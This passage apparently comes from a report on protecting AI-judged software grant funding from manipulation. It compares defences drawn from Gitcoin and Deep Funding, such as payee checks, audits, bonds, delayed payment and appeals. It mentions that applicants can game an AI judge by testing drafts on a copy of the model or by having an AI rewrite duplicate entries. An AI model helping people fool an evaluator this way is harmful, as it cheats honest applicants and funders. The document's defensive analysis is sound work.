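Even if traders don't correct a suspicious price, Gitcoin's rules for the round let an evaluator replace it. The project would then lose money on its tokens and gain no funding. The design also lets anyone pay for a jury to check a weight, mainly as a deterrent. But someone still has to notice an increase of half a point, and the evaluator who replaces the price needs better evidence than four comparisons.

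## Which defences from public goods funding carry over to an AI judge?

Gitcoin built most of its defences to count how many independent people supported a project. An AI judge that reads code does not count supporters, but the defences can still help if organisers apply them to the people who get paid, the jurors whose answers the models copy, or the submitted work.

### Checking payees and jurors instead of donors

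Identity checks carry over if organisers check recipients instead of donors. Gitcoin's round 14 had almost 45,000 donors to check, and most of them directed little money. Deep Funding's $350,000 round has 98 main repositories, so its organisers can check each one much more thoroughly.

A payee has far more to gain than a donor from faking proof that they are a real person. In the example from *Knowledge Transfer*, a set of these proofs costs $110.10 to fake, which is a small expense for someone who expects a $10,000 grant. Even genuine proof doesn't show who wrote the software. Some of tea's first participants tried to claim other developers' packages, so payees should also have to prove that they control the code.

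Organisers can use these checks to recognise an owner who enters the same project several times. The owner can get around them by registering some of the entries in friends' names. But the friends would receive the money and could keep it, a risk that someone with 100 fake donor accounts doesn't face.

Jurors also need a real identity check, and Deep Funding asks them only for an ENS name. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* lists this as an advantage over quadratic funding, where every voter must pass checks. That reasoning works for traders, who risk their own money and gain nothing from extra accounts, but not for jurors, who risk nothing.

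A stricter defence is to verify people in person. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) lists this among the measures that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 to modernise grant assessment "for the age of AI". Meeting every payee would exclude the many crypto developers who work under pseudonyms. Organisers could limit strict checks to large payments, but owners would then have a reason to split their projects to stay below the limit.

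### One reward for work that overlaps

Gitcoin's cluster matching gives projects less matching money when their donors behave alike. The equivalent for an AI judge is a rule that entries with the same authors, code or evidence share one reward. In the earlier example, an owner who split a project into four raised its share of a $100,000 fund from $10,000 to $21,739. If the four pieces have to share one reward, the owner gets $10,000 again.

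Simple checks can catch crude copies, as they did with tea's fake packages. An attacker could have an AI rewrite each copy so that no two share any code, but the money would still have to go to someone.

The rule would also penalise several kinds of honest people:

- **Maintainers of several useful projects.** Suppose one person maintains two unrelated libraries, and both score 8 in a $100,000 fund with nine other projects that also score 8. The maintainer should receive $18,182 but gets only $10,000 if the libraries share one reward.
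- **Developers who build on other people's code.** A rule against shared code would treat the browser Brave as a partial copy of Chromium, although open-source licences allow such reuse.
- **Members of large organisations.** If a common organisation counted as overlap, the 45 repositories in Deep Funding's trial would have shared three rewards, because they came from three groups.
- **People who use the same AI tools.** Strangers sent curl near-identical bug reports because their tools had found the same flaws.

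Organisers can reduce this harm by having the judge score an overlapping group as a whole. On a ten-point scale, this doesn't help the maintainer with two libraries, because no group can score 16. It works better with Deep Funding's comparisons, where a juror can rate the pair as worth twice as much as a single library.

Shared evidence is easier to handle than shared authors or code. If four entries cite the same 10,000 users, those users should count once. Similarity discounts carry over to an AI judge if software finds the overlaps but a person decides what they mean before anyone loses money.

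### Secret votes for jurors

MACI stops voters from proving to a briber how they voted. Deep Funding has few jurors, and each can influence a lot of money, so bribery is a more serious risk there than among thousands of small donors.

A secret ballot for jurors would need changes, because Deep Funding's jurors also explain their votes, and the organisers plan to publish the evaluations when the round ends. A juror could agree with a briber to include an odd phrase in the explanation or to answer with an unusual multiplier such as 137. Either would let the briber identify the vote after publication, even if the organisers removed the juror's name.

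To prevent this, the organisers could offer a short list of multipliers and publish only the combined weights. But then outsiders could not measure each juror's influence the way Gasquez did for the trial. With about four comparisons per project, the combined weights would also reveal much about individual votes. A briber can still pay according to the result, and needs to persuade fewer people when the jury is small.

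Secret ballots therefore carry over to jurors with these changes, but they don't protect the AI judge itself. Applicants who know the model and its instructions can test drafts on an exact copy and learn how the judge will score them without bribing it.

### Should the judge's criteria be secret?

Organisers can take away that copy by hiding the judge's instructions or changing them between rounds. There is good evidence that people game a formula once they know it. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Their data covered about 18 million urban residents whom officials interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Families with a score of 47 or less out of 100 qualified.

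Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. Many more families then scored at the cut-off than just above it. Household surveys that didn't affect benefits showed no such jump. Camacho and Conover also looked for places where many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997.

Hiding the formula from applicants might not have prevented this. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests local politicians changed answers to win votes. An AI allocator has insiders too, including organisers who choose the evidence and jurors who know how the scoring works.

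Colombia later kept its formula confidential. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, objects that people now struggle to challenge their scores. The government replied that people would cheat if they knew how the system worked. Both are probably right, so secrecy is hard to combine with appeals.

Making the criteria harder to game may reduce the need for secrecy. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants could earn money if an app classified them as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person, based only on how they used their phones. When participants learned how the classification rule worked, standard models lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance.

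The researchers also measured how hard it was for people to change each behaviour. Sending more messages was easier than receiving more, and changing the average length of calls was easier than changing how much their length varied. Models that accounted for this difficulty performed only about 8% worse when participants knew the rule.

For a software fund, this suggests giving little weight to GitHub stars, which are cheap to buy, and more weight to whether established projects use the software. But the experiment used simple rules that add up measured behaviour. Nobody has a list of what a language model responds to in a grant application, or of how hard each item is to fake.

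Björkegren and colleagues also criticise the common practice of keeping a rule secret and updating it regularly. The rule can leak, and in their simulations the updates sometimes failed to settle on a rule that worked. Secrecy protects even less when an organiser uses one of a few leading models, since applicants can test their text on all of them.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the criteria secret for a limited time. Before the round, organisers would publish their goals, the kinds of evidence that count and the role of AI. They would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the judge's exact instructions, so that others would notice if they changed the instructions to help a friend. After scoring, they would release the instructions for use in appeals, then write new ones for the next round. This arrangement is untested and offers no protection against insiders.

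### When does a random audit deter cheating?

Buterin and colleagues proposed audits and heavy penalties for quadratic funding. Random audits by people suit an AI judge too, because an auditor can check claims that the judge has only read.

Suppose cheating brings a gain of G if nobody notices. Organisers detect it with probability p, in which case the cheat loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)G − pF, so cheating doesn't pay when

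pF > (1 − p)G

If G is $10,000 and p is 10%, F must exceed $90,000. The table gives the threshold for other chances of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $10,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $190,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 |
| 25% | $30,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $2,500 |

The chance of detection, p, is lower than the share of entries that organisers audit, unless auditors catch all the cheating in those entries. If they audit 20% of entries and catch half of the cheating in them, p is 10%.

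In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) derive the same condition for a fund that gives equal prizes to the k highest-scoring applicants. With B audits and a fine of c times the prize, nobody gains by lying if (1 + c)(B/k) ≥ 1. B/k is the chance of an audit, so a 10% chance again requires a fine of at least nine times the prize. They also prove that a fund with no audits can prevent lying only if it ignores everything applicants report about themselves.

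The audits cover only applicants who could have gained by lying. If 1,000 projects apply and 98 get money, ten audits spread over all applicants give each a 1% chance of being checked. Limiting the audits to the winners raises each winner's chance to about 10%. If all applicants who could gain by lying would gain the same amount, choosing among them at random is the best policy or close to it. An AI allocator's payments vary, and deterring lies that would gain more money requires a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection, so organisers should audit large payments more often.

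Established projects are easier to deter because they have something to lose. The owner who splits a project gains $11,739 but would lose an honest payment of $10,000 if disqualified. Disqualification alone deters splitting if the chance of detection is above 54%. Splitting also exposes the owner to more audits. If organisers audit each entry with 18% probability, they have a 55% chance of examining at least one of the four pieces, assuming that one piece is enough to reveal the rest. A fake project has no honest payment to lose, so disqualification doesn't add to its penalty.

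### What auditors should check

Auditors should check facts instead of scoring the entry again, because people often disagree about quality. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six AI models' scores with experts' scores for 2,267 UK grant applications. The best model's average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, but the reviewers' average correlation with each other was only 0.24. Members of the final panels agreed with each other somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.38, while the model's correlation with individual panel members was 0.14.

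If an auditor gives a project 5 and the AI gave it 8, the owner may have fooled the AI, or the auditor may have different taste. An auditor can more confidently settle whether the same people wrote four entries, whether the cited sources exist, or whether any independent software uses a package. Persuasive writing is much harder to audit, because an applicant who describes weak work in impressive terms may not have said anything false.

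Random selection also lets organisers estimate how common cheating is, as Gitcoin did with fake donors. If 20 random audits find no cheating, organisers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%, provided the auditors would recognise cheating if it were there.

The cost of an audit depends on how thorough it is. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* gives a cost of roughly $40 per proposal for the usual first review. A serious fact check could take 12 hours, as long as curl's slowest bug reports take to check. At $100 an hour, checking half of Deep Funding's 98 repositories this thoroughly would cost about $59,000, or 17% of the fund. Checking a tenth would cost about $12,000 but would need much larger penalties to deter cheating.

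### Why more punishment isn't always better

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model applicants who can either improve their work or fake it. In their example, an applicant loses 0.6 units by earning a credential and 0.2 by faking a report of their assets. Being caught leaves them 2 units worse off than being accepted. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

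The switch happens at 20%. Once audits have deterred cheating, more audits only add chances to accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend the lowest level of auditing that makes cheating unprofitable.

Organisers can reach that level with many audits and small penalties or with few audits and large ones. Suppose auditors catch every cheat they audit but also wrongly condemn 2% of the honest teams they audit, and each condemned team loses its $10,000 grant and pays a penalty. With a 10% audit rate and a $90,000 penalty, one honest team in 500 loses $100,000. With a 50% audit rate and a $10,000 penalty, one in 100 loses $20,000. The average loss is $200 per honest team in both cases, but far fewer small teams could survive losing $100,000 than losing $20,000.

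In the model, an organisation that isn't harmed by false accusations chooses harsh penalties and few audits, because audits cost money. Someone who also cared about the accused would choose more audits and milder penalties.

Organisers should publish the audit rate but not which entries they will examine. In the model, hiding the rate doesn't improve deterrence, because applicants respond to the rate they expect. This result assumes they don't overestimate it. Choosing the entries by public random draw would prevent organisers from sparing their friends.

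### What can organisers take from an anonymous cheat?

A $90,000 penalty doesn't deter cheats if the organisers can't collect it. An applicant known only by a wallet address can take the money, abandon the address and apply again under another one. A ban doesn't help either, because the applicant can open a new account, as users banned by curl did. The penalty F is then zero, and cheating remains profitable at any chance of detection below 100%. Even if organisers catch 90% of cheats, a cheat who stands to gain $10,000 expects to make $1,000, minus the cost of cheating.

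A bond solves this by making applicants hand over money before they can cheat. But a $90,000 bond for a $10,000 grant would exclude almost everyone who needs the grant. With a more realistic bond of $1,000, the organisers would have to detect 91% of cheating to make it unprofitable.

The conditions under which an applicant loses the bond also matter. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, written after a 2021 funding round, suggests that each voter lock up 1 ether and get it back when the round ends. Someone with ten accounts would need 10 ether, but borrowing it for two weeks at 5% annual interest would cost only about 0.02 ether. Making cheats forfeit the bond is a much stronger deterrent, because anyone who borrowed the ether would still have to repay the loan.

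Deep Funding's organisers are considering a deposit for new entries that would rise without limit as people nominate more projects. An honest maintainer would lose it if their work turned out to be less valuable than they hoped, while a cheat whose fake project got a high value would keep it. Deposits carry over to an AI judge if applicants forfeit them for proven deception and not for a low score.

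### Delayed payment and clawback

Delaying payment gives people more time to notice a fake project. Suppose organisers pay $2,000 of a $10,000 grant at once and the rest a year later. They have a 10% chance of detecting a fake project before the first payment, and there is a 50% chance that its lack of real users will have exposed it before the second.

The cheat collects the first payment 90% of the time and the second 45% of the time, for an expected $5,400. The delay alone nearly halves the profit. If the organisers also hold a bond until the end, they have a 55% chance of taking it, so a bond of about $9,800 is enough to cancel the expected profit. Without the delay, the bond would have to exceed $90,000.

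That is still a large bond for a small team. Organisers could lower it by paying less up front or checking more carefully during the year. They could also treat part of a project's honest earnings from earlier rounds as its bond, though this favours established teams.

Delayed payment carries over almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI chose the project. The Sovereign Tech Fund and Polybrain already pay teams as they complete their work. The main drawback is that honest teams have to wait for their money. One Polybrain team couldn't finish its work after the token it was being paid in lost value. In retroactive funding, teams have already waited until after the work to be funded, so delayed payment makes them wait again. Organisers could shorten the wait for projects that independent software already uses.

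A shorter delay can also help. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* describes a grace period between the end of a round and the release of matching funds, when organisers verify projects' identities and look for fake voters. With an AI judge, organisers could use this time to rescore every entry with a second model and complete the random audits.

A clawback requires recipients to return money they have already received. It fails if the recipient is anonymous and has spent or moved the money. It can work if the recipient has signed a contract under a legal name, although suing someone in another country could easily cost more than $10,000. Even a successful clawback leaves a cheat no worse off than before they cheated, unless it includes a penalty.

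dwddao and colleagues point out that retroactive funding can reward good results but can't penalise harm. In the discussion below their post, one participant asked whether payment in stages and clawbacks would reduce uncertainty or only add administration. Another argued that funders should take money back only from teams that fail to deliver or hide what they did, and not from those whose honest experiments fail.

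The post also describes "allocation bonds", for which the people who choose projects, rather than the projects themselves, would put up money. They would profit if later evaluations confirmed their choices and lose money if not. Jurors could post such bonds too, but this would give them a reason to predict what later evaluators will say, as Deep Funding's traders already do.

### Limits on payments and applications

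A cap on each project's payment, like the ones in Gitcoin's round 24, limits how much an applicant can gain by exploiting a flaw in an AI judge, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter them. But it also gives owners more reason to split a project into several entries. If a project deserves $45,000 and the cap is $15,000, its owner can collect the full amount by entering it as three projects. The cap therefore has to apply to each verified payee or group of related entries.

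A cap also conflicts with Deep Funding's aim of paying the best projects much more than the rest. If payments followed Zipf's law, as the organisers expect, the leading project in the $350,000 round would receive about $68,000. A $15,000 cap would reduce payments to the top four projects by about $81,000 in total. Caps carry over to a new or poorly tested judge, and organisers could raise them as audits provide evidence that its scores are sound.

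Organisers can also limit the number of applications. Salmon reports that UKRI let each research organisation lead only one application for one of its awards, and based the limit for another on the organisation's number of research staff. This reduces the number of attempts to fool a judge, but institutions then have to choose which applications to submit. Salmon cites a warning from a review of peer review that some institutions have little experience in making such choices. Independent developers have no institution to choose for them, so a software fund would have to limit entries per verified person.

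### A second list in case the first one fails

*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* argues that keeping a model's predictions in reserve could deter attackers, because organisers could base payouts on them instead. Gitcoin has switched methods before, using cluster matching instead of the ordinary formula in round 18.

A fallback for an AI judge is useful only if a trick that fools the judge doesn't also work on the fallback. A second model that reads the same applications may share the first one's weaknesses. Deep Funding's market started from the weights of the trial's winning model, so it isn't an independent check on that model. Better fallbacks include payments from an earlier round, a list that experts made before applications opened, and equal payments to every project that passes basic checks.

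Comparing the two lists could also expose suspicious projects, but a $10,000 fraud could easily go unnoticed, because even the best model in Gitcoin's 2025 prediction challenge was typically off by more than that.

Someone also has to decide when to switch from the judge to the fallback, and organisers might be tempted to choose whichever favours their associates. They could set a rule in advance, such as switching if audits find cheating in more than 10% of entries. But a project due to receive $5,000 from the judge and $20,000 from the fallback could then gain $15,000 by submitting enough obvious fakes to trigger the switch. An independent fallback carries over for emergencies, but the people who decide when to use it should preferably not know what each project would receive.

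### When an algorithm makes the first decision

Research funders have begun to let AI reject applications. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone read them. Its follow-up, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), reports that the network agreed to review all the applications again after a backlash.

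The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has people check the proposals its AI models flag for rejection. In one round described in Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three models flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 (38%) of these, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Of the 638 proposals that reached specialist review, 34 were funded. If the 76 had been as good as the others, about four of them would have been funded. They were probably worse, but nobody knows by how much, because no specialist reviewed them.

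In an earlier trial in 2022, the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process without letting them affect the results. The models and two human reviewers rejected one proposal that the normal process went on to fund. The reviewers knew that the models had flagged it, which may have influenced them. Auditors of an AI judge should therefore examine an entry before they see its score.

Other screening systems have done much worse. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested automated screening on proposals to a national programme in India. A system based on a language model excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee later selected.

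These checks protect honest applicants from wrongful rejection, but they don't catch people who fool the AI. At "la Caixa", a proposal that fools the models still goes to specialists, who read it in full, so the AI can't award money by itself. In a system where a high score leads directly to payment, nobody reads the winning entries unless the organisers audit them. An AI allocator therefore needs random human audits of entries that score well and appeals to a human for those that score badly.

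### Who can appeal?

Appeals are particularly important for people whom other defences treat unfairly, such as a maintainer whose two libraries had to share a reward or someone who lost points for an angry tone. But the "la Caixa" Foundation's rules for its 2026 call don't allow applicants to appeal a rejection at the eligibility stage.

Applicants also have to know that an AI was involved. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (October 2026) called for more transparency about how outside experts use AI to evaluate bids for EU money. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) goes further and bars reviewers from using AI to assess a proposal's merit, or to summarise it so they can avoid reading it in full. Such a ban is hard to enforce, as ICML found with its own reviewers.

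Appeals have two weaknesses as a defence against cheating. Applicants who receive too much money don't appeal, and dishonest applicants can use repeated appeals to learn what the judge rewards. Organisers can address the second weakness by allowing only one appeal, on factual errors only, and having a person decide it.

They can address the first by letting rivals challenge a payment. In the earlier example, each of the nine honest projects loses $1,304 when one owner splits a project, so they have a reason to look for splits. A share of the cheat's bond would give them a stronger reason. Challengers should also put up a small deposit, or projects could file large numbers of accusations against their competitors.

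Human appeals aren't practical for very small payments, such as the roughly $19 that an average dependency link in Deep Funding would bring in. Organisers could instead rescore disputed entries automatically and have people examine only patterns that affect many entries.

Appeals therefore carry over as a way to correct the judge's mistakes, and they help against cheating only if rivals can use them too.

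### The defences compared

| Defence | Original purpose | Changed form for an AI judge | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stop one donor posing as many | Check payees, their control of the code, and jurors | False claims to projects at tea | Friends' names; pseudonymous developers |
| Similarity discounts | Pay less for donors who act alike | Overlapping entries share a reward after a human check | Simple rules caught 71,710 fake packages | Copies rewritten by AI; people with several real projects |
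| Secret ballots | Stop voters proving how they voted | Hide jurors' answers and reasons | Theory and mixed results from donation rounds | No protection for the judge itself |
| Hidden criteria | Keep attackers from studying a detector | Secret until scoring ends, then published | Colombia's poverty score; Kenyan experiment | Insiders; practice on similar models |
| Random audits | Deter fraud | Fact checks on a random sample of payees | Theory only for AI allocators | Persuasive writing; penalties that nobody can collect |
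| Bonds | Make extra accounts expensive | Forfeited for proven deception | Calculation only | Honest teams without savings |
| Delayed payment | Allow time for checks and finished work | Most of the money waits for signs of real use | Used by the Sovereign Tech Fund and Polybrain | Hardship for honest teams |
| Clawback | Recover misused money | Contract with a legally identified payee | Proposals only | Anonymous payees |
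| Caps | Limit what one project can take | One cap per payee or related group | Used in Gitcoin's round 24 | Underpays the most valuable work |
| Fallback allocation | Replace a distorted result | Different evidence and an independent decision to switch | Gitcoin's 2025 predictions, never used for payments | Small frauds; sabotage |
| Appeals | Correct wrongful exclusion | One human review, plus challenges by rivals | CRANE's reversal; proposals reinstated at "la Caixa" | Payments too small to review |
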